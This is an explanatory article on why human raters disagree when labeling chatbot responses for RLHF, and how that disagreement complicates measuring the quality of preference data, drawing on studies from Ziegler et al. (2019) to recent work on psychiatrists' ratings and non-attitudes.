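# Annotator disagreement on subjective tasks, and why it makes supervision quality hard to measure

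## How human judgments become training labels

Annotator disagreement is variation in the labels that different people give the same item. It arises wherever people grade or sort material by judgment. It has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's opinions of what those models write. A rater, or annotator, is a person who gives such an opinion, or a model that stands in for one. When two competent raters read the same pair of answers and choose differently, one of them may have made a mistake, the question may have been too hard for both, or they may have different preferences. Usually nobody finds out which explanation is right, and the developer still has to decide what to put in the training data.

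### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train a model on human opinions. A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives, so developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers and then use human opinions.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day, and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other has headings and lists, and includes more detailed advice, such as dimming the lights for the last hour before bed and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. If a rater compares the two and picks the long one, the developer stores a preference label, a record of which of two responses to the same prompt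 a rater judged better. According to Shen, Sharma and Qin's *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), every dataset of this type contains at least the prompt, the two responses and a mark on the preferred one.

Lambert describes an early interface at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that let raters choose from eight grades of preference, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. Anthropic's researchers reduced these grades to a two-way signal before training on them. A rater who found the long sleep answer only slightly better and a rater who found it far better would therefore have produced the same training label.

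From many thousands of such records the developer trains a reward model, usually by adapting the language model itself. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. Training pushes the score of each chosen response above the score of its rejected partner. The gap between two scores then predicts how likely a rater is to choose one response over the other. Most developers convert the gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. The data records which response a rater chose, but not whether anybody slept better. A high score also doesn't mean that a response is correct because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer only had to beat the alternative on the screen, and sometimes both were wrong.

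In the last step, the language model writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. If raters tended to prefer headings and lists, the model will produce more of them, even on prompts no rater saw. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies repeat this process, revising the preference data, the reward model and the safety policies together. The raters' instructions change too. In the vendor contracts that Lambert describes, comparisons arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early ones, while both sides are still deciding what they want the raters to do.

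### Three kinds of question

A preference label has the same form whatever the rater had to decide, but what a rater needs to answer correctly varies a lot from question to question.

Whether a sum is right is a checkable question. Anyone who carefully follows the agreed procedure gets the same answer, so when two raters differ, at least one of them has made a mistake. Creative tasks can also include checkable questions. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter g. A short program can test whether each sentence does, but the result doesn't show whether the poem is good.

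The question "Is this research argument sound?" also has an answer, but the rater may be unable to reach it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls such tasks hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A poll of physicists in 1880 would have produced the wrong majority label, however carefully it was run.

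The question "Which poem is better?" may have no single answer. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhymed verses in which the fish declares that the world is vast, and the other wrote looser lines that joke about a three-second memory. Two raters could prefer different poems without either making an error. More time or training might help them explain their preferences more clearly without bringing them any closer to agreement.

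The research argument and the poems both involve what this literature calls subjective or fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no agreed procedure for checking an answer, so competent raters can disagree, though they may rarely do so. Bowkis and colleagues count recognizing a bus in a photograph as fuzzy because it is hard to write down what makes the answer correct, even though people do it easily and well.

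Developers have often asked raters some version of "which response is more helpful and harmless?", which mixes all of these. With the two answers about sleep, a rater can look up whether morning light helps to set the body clock, but she can't find out whether this particular user would sleep better on the long answer than on the short one, or whether someone with a serious disorder would come to harm because the short one never mentions a doctor. Whether a page of lists is nicer to read than one plain sentence is a matter of taste. She weighs these things as she sees fit and records a single choice.

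*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the mixture is the normal case. The study gathered 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from mathematics to humor, and compared three models for predicting them. The first used only the results of computer programs, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The second also used written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third was trained directly on the texts and the judgments. The third model predicted the judgments better than the second in every field, so the written criteria did not capture everything that people shared in their preferences. Criteria and programs together accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61 to 85% in peer review, creative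 writing and humor. Even in mathematics, they left 8 to 26% unaccounted for, depending on the task.

The result for mathematics is less odd than it sounds, because one of the tasks was to predict which contributions the maintainers of mathlib, a library of machine-checked mathematics, would accept. A proof can pass the checker and still be clumsy, so people decide whether it goes in. The study's conclusions are limited, though, because its judgments are existing prizes, acceptances and votes, which differ from paid raters' comparisons of two chatbot answers. Spangher and colleagues also do not claim that the leftover portion is tacit knowledge, only that they have ruled out a number of other explanations.

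An ordinary preference label combines the answers to several questions, but a developer can separate some of them by asking each one individually. *TasteRoute* (2026), a project on matching video generators to individual users, had nine annotators first judge whether each video was acceptable under a shared rubric and then rank the videos by personal preference. The project deliberately left the rankings uncalibrated because it wanted to record differences in taste.

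### What the labels are supposed to track

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments he had worked on at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2024) described the general problem as a two-way classification task in which "we don't have access to the ground truth", the true labels normally used to grade the classifier. His examples were which of two assistant responses is better or less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. He said developers can pay people to answer such questions for now, but the questions will eventually become too hard for that.

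Leike says both that the ground truth "is out there somewhere" and that these tasks might lack one crisp, correct answer. The first description fits the case of the agent that may have harmed someone, because something happened whether or not anyone looked. It is doubtful that the goldfish poems have a ground truth until somebody specifies the target, which is what a set of labels is meant to track. The target might be truth, usefulness to the person who asked, or the preferences of a stated population. For example, a survey could find out which poem most British ten-year-olds would prefer. When raters are asked only "which is better?", they choose the target for themselves.

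Developers are often vague about what their labels are meant to capture. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that little was known about what it means for one preference dataset to be better than another. Lambert still lists as unresolved whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether preferences expressed at work carry over to the people who will use the product. If the target is what users want but the labels record how contractors interpreted the instructions, the labels can differ from what users want even when no one has been careless.

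Gold labels are the labels treated as correct when testing a model or a rater. For an objective feature, such as whether a file is in a valid format, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends a direct measurement or one careful annotator. For harmfulness, quality or tone, it recommends several raters because they will often disagree and have biases. The gold label on a subjective task is then usually the raters' majority vote. *SERUM* (2026) is a system that labels what people in video recordings are doing and what they intend. Five colleagues with expertise in the field judged its output, and by majority vote they rated 88.3% of the labels accurate. Their agreement was 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

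*BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots apply a user's remembered preferences only when appropriate, set a stricter rule and kept only the cases on which all three annotators agreed. The discarded cases included distinctive formatting styles in formal messages, which some annotators found readable and others found out of place. Discarding such cases makes the remaining gold labels cleaner, but a model's score on them doesn't measure how it handles the cases that annotators disagreed on.

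Measurement theory distinguishes between reliability, which is how far repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity, which is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Raters who always choose the longer response would produce perfectly reliable labels, because they, or other raters with the same habit, would choose the same responses again. But if the labels are meant to show which response leads to better sleep, they would have little validity, except to the extent that longer responses contain better advice. Researchers can measure reliability from the labels alone by collecting them twice, but they cannot measure validity from the labels alone because it depends on the target.

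The same terms apply to labels made by models. Human supervision consists of training labels made by people, and synthetic supervision consists of training labels made by a model, even if the model applies principles written by people. Synthetic labels are far cheaper, and Lambert reports that academic studies find synthetic preference data roughly as good as human data. Leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mix of the two the latest models are trained on.

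Comparing two sources of labels means comparing their supervision quality, which is how well a set of labels leads a model trained on it to do what the target requires. This is hard to measure without true labels. Shen and colleagues compared four public preference datasets by training reward models on each and counting how often the reward model scored the chosen response higher, both on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. On RewardBench, 10,000 examples from one dataset did better than 140,000 from another, which is good evidence that size is a poor guide to quality. But both tests use existing labels for which response should win, so they measure how well one set of labels predicts another. The results are informative about the target only if the second set is more valid than the first.

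Measuring the quality of labels requires better labels to compare them with. For a sum, the developer can get these by redoing the calculation. For a research argument, the developer can hire a more expert judge while one is available, but Leike expects the supply to run out as AI systems take on harder work. Bowkis and colleagues think this approach already fails on some research tasks, because even expert approval doesn't indicate that the work is correct. For poems, the developer can always find a more distinguished panel, but its verdicts are also human judgments and will vary too.

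## How often raters disagree

When two raters each choose the better of two AI responses, they usually agree on 60 to 80% of the pairs. This share of matching labels is called raw agreement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a range of 63 to 77% for three early studies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Raters choosing at random would agree on half the pairs, so raters clearly share some standards. Still, a developer who asks a second person to check a label can expect a different answer about a quarter to a third of the time.

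### From the first experiments to recent datasets

An early OpenAI experiment already ran into the problem. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, on the choices of freelancers from the labeling company Scale AI. In one task the freelancers read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. In another they read a Reddit post with four summaries and picked the best. The researchers sent 5% of the items to five freelancers each. Two freelancers picked the same continuation 38% of the time and the same summary 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Two of the authors, who labeled a sample of the same items, agreed with each other 62% and 61% of the time. (The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the rates between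 authors and freelancers, but the more detailed table in its appendix gives those as 44% and 38%.)

Ziegler and colleagues thought much of the disagreement came from the task. A rater may be able to say whether a summary is accurate, whether it is grammatical and whether it covers the important points. But often all four summaries had some flaw, and the rater had to decide which flaw mattered least. The researchers found this hard to do consistently themselves. Careless raters were also hard to catch, because a careful rater would disagree with the others fairly often too.

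In 97% of comparisons, the freelancers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a summary written by a person. Ziegler and colleagues had told them to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. The researchers suspected that some freelancers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because that is quick to do, but they did not detect this during training. They doubted that collecting more labels and averaging them would solve all of these problems, and suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary or to correct it. Raters who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that each problem is real.

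OpenAI's later studies report higher rates, though for different tasks and with fewer options. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback in a 2020 study of summaries, and the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained a model to follow instructions in 2022, found that their raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The low figure of 63% in Casper and colleagues' range probably comes from the third study, by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, also from 2022.

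*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much raters agree about responses to the kinds of requests people make of chatbots, using individual raters' judgments from two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses and could call it a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers inferred each rater's preference from the difference between the two scores. They report agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighting treats a slight preference against a tie as a smaller disagreement than two strong preferences in opposite directions. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, more often over things like length and format than over outright errors.

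Agreement coefficients can also be low on tasks that don't involve chatbots. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites coefficients of 0.27 for GoEmotions, in which raters named the emotions in short texts, and 0.46 for HateXplain, in which they identified hate speech.

Two other studies compare raters with different training. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) includes a small comparison of trained in-house raters with members of the public. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked psychiatrists to rate chatbots' replies to people with mental-health problems.

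| Study | Year | Who rated | What they judged | Raters per item | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Freelancers | Best of four continuations; best of four summaries | 5, on the repeated items | No | 38%; 46% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Two authors | The same | 2 | No | 62%; 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2020 | Raters against researchers | Summaries | – | – | 77% |
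| Ouyang and colleagues, from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Screened raters | Responses to instructions | – | – | 72.6% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | 2024 | Trained in-house group against outside group | Better of two responses | 2 groups | Yes | 70% |
| MultiPref, from Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | Annotators | Better of two responses | 4 | Yes | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
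| HelpSteer2 with all annotations, from Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | Annotators | Helpfulness of each response, 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 | Equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 2026 | Psychiatrists | Mental-health responses on eight scales, 1 to 5 | 3 | Equal scores | Intraclass correlation 0.087 to 0.295 |

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Some of the differences between the rows have little to do with the raters, the simplest being the number of options. The authors' 61% agreement on four summaries is further above chance than 63% on two responses would be, even though it is lower.

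The way ties are counted can change the agreement rate a great deal, even when the raters' judgments stay the same. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, the two groups judged 209 pairs, and each group could call a pair equal. Their verdicts matched on 70% of the pairs and were opposite on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. Counting each of those as half an agreement would raise the rate to 83%. Dropping every pair that either group called a tie could raise it to as much as 94%, depending on how many of the matching verdicts were ties.

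Agreement also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Ziegler and colleagues expected raters to disagree most over similar outputs, which are common in preference data because the same model often writes both responses. Ouyang and colleagues' figure of about 73% would result if raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, since two randomly chosen raters would then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16². It would also result if raters were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. Every label carries some information about what most raters prefer in the first case, but more than half of the labels carry none in the second. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two cases. A developer could also raise the rate without improving the raters, by adding pairs in which one response is obviously bad.

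The share of disputed items also grows with the number of raters. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, two raters would differ on 27% of the pairs, but four raters would fail to be unanimous on 50%. This makes it hard to compare the 39% of diverging pairs in MultiPref with the 24% in HelpSteer2, where the number of raters varied. Which dataset has more disagreement also depends on how strong a disagreement must be to count. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

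Finally, developers often remove disagreement before anyone measures it. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among raters they had chosen partly for agreeing with the researchers. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back before calculating their figure of 0.389.

### Whether experts agree more

In the 2019 experiment, the authors agreed with each other considerably more often than the freelancers did. But they had written the instructions and presumably discussed what a good summary was, so they may have agreed more because they shared an understanding of the task rather than because they were experts in summarizing. They still picked different summaries almost 40% of the time.

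In a harder test, Jafari and colleagues wrote prompts from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and addiction, varying how severe the condition was and how openly the user described it. One user says outright that he is drinking far more than before and that his wife asks whether he is becoming an alcoholic, while another mentions only that mornings are bad and that his wife has been giving him looks. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

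Three certified psychiatrists then rated all 360 responses without knowing which model had written them. Rater A was a child and adolescent psychiatrist with four years of clinical experience, and Rater B was an adult psychiatrist with thirteen years. Rater C had eight years of experience, treated both groups and emphasized cultural context. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. Two scales covered the severity and likelihood of harm. The other six covered correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and advised professional help.

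The study's main statistic is the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, all below 0.40, the usual cutoff for poor reliability. With all the scales pooled it was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from the raters and from measurement error. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability, but no scale reached 0.60, the usual cutoff for good reliability.

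Krippendorff's alpha looks even worse. It was negative on four of the eight scales, meaning the raters agreed less than expected by chance, and it was −0.203 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one rater scoring responses high when the others scored them low. The raters' averages suggest a simpler explanation, that they used different parts of the scale. Rater A's mean score for boundaries was 3.8 and Rater C's was 2.1, and a gap that large can make alpha negative even if the raters rank the responses in a similar order. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was tiny but positive, which fits this explanation better than it fits raters ranking the responses in opposite orders.

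Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In an interview afterwards, Rater C explained that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The psychiatrists' broader priorities differed too. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again. Rater C thought that advice suited to one cultural community might be completely wrong for another.

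Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are principled differences that more training or discussion could not resolve without making someone give up a reasonable clinical philosophy. The interviews support this to some extent, but the boundaries scale also contributed to the disagreement. A score of 2 described responses that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 required both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that referred the user to a doctor but never mentioned being an AI fitted neither description. Rater C could reasonably give it a 2 for the missing disclaimer, and Rater A a 4 for the referral. If the study had asked separately whether the response said it came from an AI, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed almost every time. They would still have disagreed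 about whether a chatbot must always say so, and rewording the scale could not resolve that.

The paper also emphasizes that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous topics. Responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts had a mean absolute deviation of 0.598 points between raters, against 0.461 for responses that risked punishing the behavior of people with ADHD. This difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale, and the highest value, 0.602, was for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. On the printed scales for harm, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Rater C gave the highest scores of the three raters, at 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, which the paper takes to mean that Rater C saw the most danger. Unless Rater C used the scales backwards, this psychiatrist saw less danger in the responses than the other two raters did, and still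 gave them the lowest marks for quality.

It isn't clear how much of this disagreement would appear in preference labels. A psychiatrist who gives every response one point less than a colleague would still choose the same response from each pair. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that two good raters would often use the numbers differently, and they switched to comparisons partly for that reason. Strictness would therefore matter less in a comparison, but raters would still have different priorities. Raters B and C might well choose differently between a warm reply with no disclaimer and a cold reply with a careful disclaimer.

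The study had no lay raters, so it can't show whether psychiatrists agree more or less than other people would. It does show that certified specialists with shared instructions can disagree a great deal, which Jafari and colleagues call an existence proof that needs replication with other panels. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Some disagreement among psychiatrists is to be expected. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, where kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, and clinicians diagnosing a patient have far more information than raters judging a single chatbot reply. Rater B pointed out that the raters had to imagine who would receive each response and might have imagined different people.

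### How much goes unreported

The table may not be representative, because it includes only studies that measured agreement and published the result. Jafari and colleagues say that most major papers on training from human feedback leave agreement statistics out of their methods sections, citing Casper and colleagues. But the sections of that paper on human feedback and on disclosure give no count of how many papers report agreement. Casper and colleagues quote the rates from the three early studies and recommend that companies disclose how they check consistency between raters and how their reward models treat disagreement. This recommendation suggests that such disclosure was not routine in 2023. Most papers may well omit agreement figures, but the claim needs better evidence than this citation.

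Outsiders often cannot calculate the missing figures themselves. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined labels, and Zhang and colleagues needed help from the datasets' creators to release the individual judgments. Belay and colleagues looked for datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, and found that those with each annotator's labels were still scarce, particularly in languages other than English.

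## What disagreement consists of

A developer can see from individual labels that two raters chose differently, but not why. Suppose one rater prefers the one-sentence answer about sleep and another prefers the long answer with headings. This difference could have at least five causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A slip is a label that the rater would take back after a second look. For example, a rater might skim a long answer, miss its advice to see a clinician, and reject it when she would have chosen it if she had read to the end. Shorter sessions would prevent some slips, and a second check would catch some.

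Raters may disagree because the question is underspecified, meaning it leaves out a fact the answer depends on. "How can I improve my sleep quality?" could come from someone who has had a bad week or someone who hasn't slept properly for a year. If the raters imagine different people, each rater's judgment can be right for the person they imagined. Adding one more sentence to the prompt might lead them to agree.

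Two raters who imagine the same user may still differ in taste or values. One likes plain prose, while the other thinks it irresponsible to give health advice without mentioning a doctor. These differences are stable, so each rater would choose the same way next month, even after learning more about the user.

The raters may also read the criterion differently. If the instructions ask for the more helpful answer, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and choose the long answer. The other may take it to mean comforting and choose the short one, because a page of lists could overwhelm someone who is tired and worried. These two raters would agree about which answer is more informative and which is more comforting, so their disagreement is not a difference in taste, though it is easy to mistake for one. The psychiatrists who scored chatbots on "boundaries" disagreed partly for this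 reason.

Finally, a rater may have no preference. If she thinks either answer would do and the form has no option for a tie, she might pick the one on the left. Her label then contains no information about which answer is better, even though she read both carefully and understood the instructions.

Raters' explanations show that they often read the same text differently, at least in one task. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. They often disagreed because they were judging the truth of different parts of the content. In about 13% of the dataset, annotators gave the same label even though they had understood the text differently.

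### Ten causes in two preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed classification of the causes of disagreement over chatbot responses. They studied the diverging pairs in MultiPref (39% of the dataset) and HelpSteer2 (24%). A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater called it a tie or had only a slight preference. The researchers identified ten causes in four classes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then independently coded 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

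| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
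| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, garbled or otherwise faulty output | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified case, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. One response described itself as robust and scalable, and the other displayed only a command prompt. In a case about length, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word response and a 53-word one.

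Length was the most common cause in both datasets, well ahead of errors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes by raters, and that developers are wrong to treat it as simple noise. (They also found that reward models trained on these labels strongly favor one response even when raters are divided.)

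The classification is good evidence that raters had something reasonable to disagree about in most of these pairs, but weaker evidence that they disagreed for that reason. Two chatbot responses nearly always differ somewhat in length, so a coder looking for a cause of disagreement will often find a difference in length. It would help to know how often responses differ as much in length when the raters agree.

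The "errors" class covers errors in the responses, not mistakes by the raters. Zhang and colleagues explain that a rater may fail to notice such an error or may think it matters less than another rater does, and the class doesn't separate these cases. Carelessness is not one of the ten causes, so if a rater clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, the resulting disagreement would probably appear in the table as a difference of opinion about length.

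The coders wrote the list of causes themselves, but they agreed only moderately on which causes explained the annotators' disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which here counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

### Answers from people with no opinion

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) objects to a different assumption, that a rater who gives an answer has a preference to report. Its argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers to several of them were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to be answering without a stable opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work by Jon Krosnick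 suggested that people give them because they want to cooperate or don't want to look ignorant, and that the results change a lot when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, which carry no information about what a rater cares about, from constructed preferences, which carry some. People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, one rater saw the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, and scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on the other. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and she may have noticed different qualities each time. The researchers accept that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than answering an abstract political question, and they expect non-attitudes mainly where raters judge things like political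 neutrality, harm or emotional support.

Testing whether people score consistently requires repeated judgments of the same thing by the same person, which are rare in preference data. One paper found some in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, 136 pairs, or 20%, had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. A much larger pool of pairs in the paper's appendix gives 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included. In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

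The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or inattention, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the sample included only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But the person who scored the greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may have thought it was fine but not known what number a fine greeting deserves. Asking raters to compare two greetings would avoid that problem, but they might still have no reason to prefer either one.

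Their other test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words and found three pairs. When one person rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

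They emphasize a pair of requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0. But the two requests may not be equivalent. One is about raising reactivity rapidly and ignoring alarms, and the other is about maximizing power output, which sounds less like sabotage. The average ratings were 80 and 65, so raters as a group saw a difference. Two questions about reverse-engineering an app are better evidence. Their average ratings were 48 and 49, yet 22% of the people who rated both rated them more than 30 points apart, so large shifts in both directions must have canceled out.

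### What filtering removes

If some labels carry no information, an obvious remedy is to drop the raters who produce them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They also describe this filter as removing only the most inconsistent raters.

According to the appendix, however, the researchers split the raters at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew panels of five people from each half and from the whole group, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of a panel rated it above 50. Compared with the whole group, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 (7.3%) changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two,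 although they come from opposite filters that could not be applied together. Filtering out the less consistent half therefore changed 11.3% of the verdicts. Some of those prompts were probably close to the cutoff and would also have changed if the researchers had dropped half the raters at random.

The measure of inconsistency, which doesn't use repeated ratings, is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The researchers used language models to sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or child harm. For each rater, they then divided the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of her ratings. A rater who answers at random gets a ratio of about 1, and one whose scores depend strongly on the theme gets a lower ratio, which counts as more consistent.

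But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts with different levels of harm. An annotator who gives a question about how schools store grades a 10 and a request for a named pupil's personal details a 90 will look less consistent than one who gives every prompt about privacy an 85, even though the first annotator may have read the prompts more carefully.

This could also explain the paper's finding that the more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is biased toward permissiveness, but it may be that people who object to whole topics tend to be stricter than people who judge each request separately. If so, dropping the "inconsistent" raters would remove a point of view along with the noise. It would barely change the demographic mix, because age, politics, education and the other traits in the data predicted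 almost none of the differences in inconsistency. The researchers say it is still an open question whether such a filter leads to a better reward model.

### Variation as information

Some researchers think developers should stop trying to remove disagreement. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 for measuring the variation among legitimate judgments instead of enforcing one interpretation. Later papers cite Barbara Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) for the view that disagreement is a useful signal. On this view, if 60 out of 100 raters find a joke offensive, that proportion is the finding, and labeling the joke "offensive" discards most of that information.

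PluriHarms gives this view some support. People with more experience of abuse online rated prompts as more harmful, and more educated people rated them as less harmful. Models also predicted ratings better when adapted to individual raters. Neither result would be likely if raters differed only because of random slips. But known traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, and 6.9% when the analysis allowed them to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to the design, since prompts that range from harmless to extreme will account for most of the variation whoever rates them. Some of the gain from adapting models to individuals could also come from learning that a person tends to use high numbers.

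Kraus and Kroll (2025) reply in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that the most extreme version of this view, which keeps every label because no answer is more valid than another, ignores the noise in any labeling task. People get tired and misunderstand instructions on subjective tasks too. Kraus and Kroll suggest that developers resolve disagreement on tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where it is noise, and preserve it on tasks such as judging whether a remark is sexist, where it draws on people's experience and beliefs. Classifying an ambiguous image falls between the two.

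This is sensible advice for simple tasks, but it doesn't work well for preference labels, which usually mix several types of question. Kraus and Kroll's own example shows how much items can vary within a task. They imagine raters separating factual statements about religion from religious opinions. Raters should mostly agree on how to label "Easter is a Christian holiday" or a claim about which religions are most peaceful, but Kraus and Kroll expect them to divide over a sympathetic remark about some men's misery that ends "Bless them!" A rater who calls the Easter sentence an opinion has probably made a mistake, but the same label on the blessing probably isn't one.

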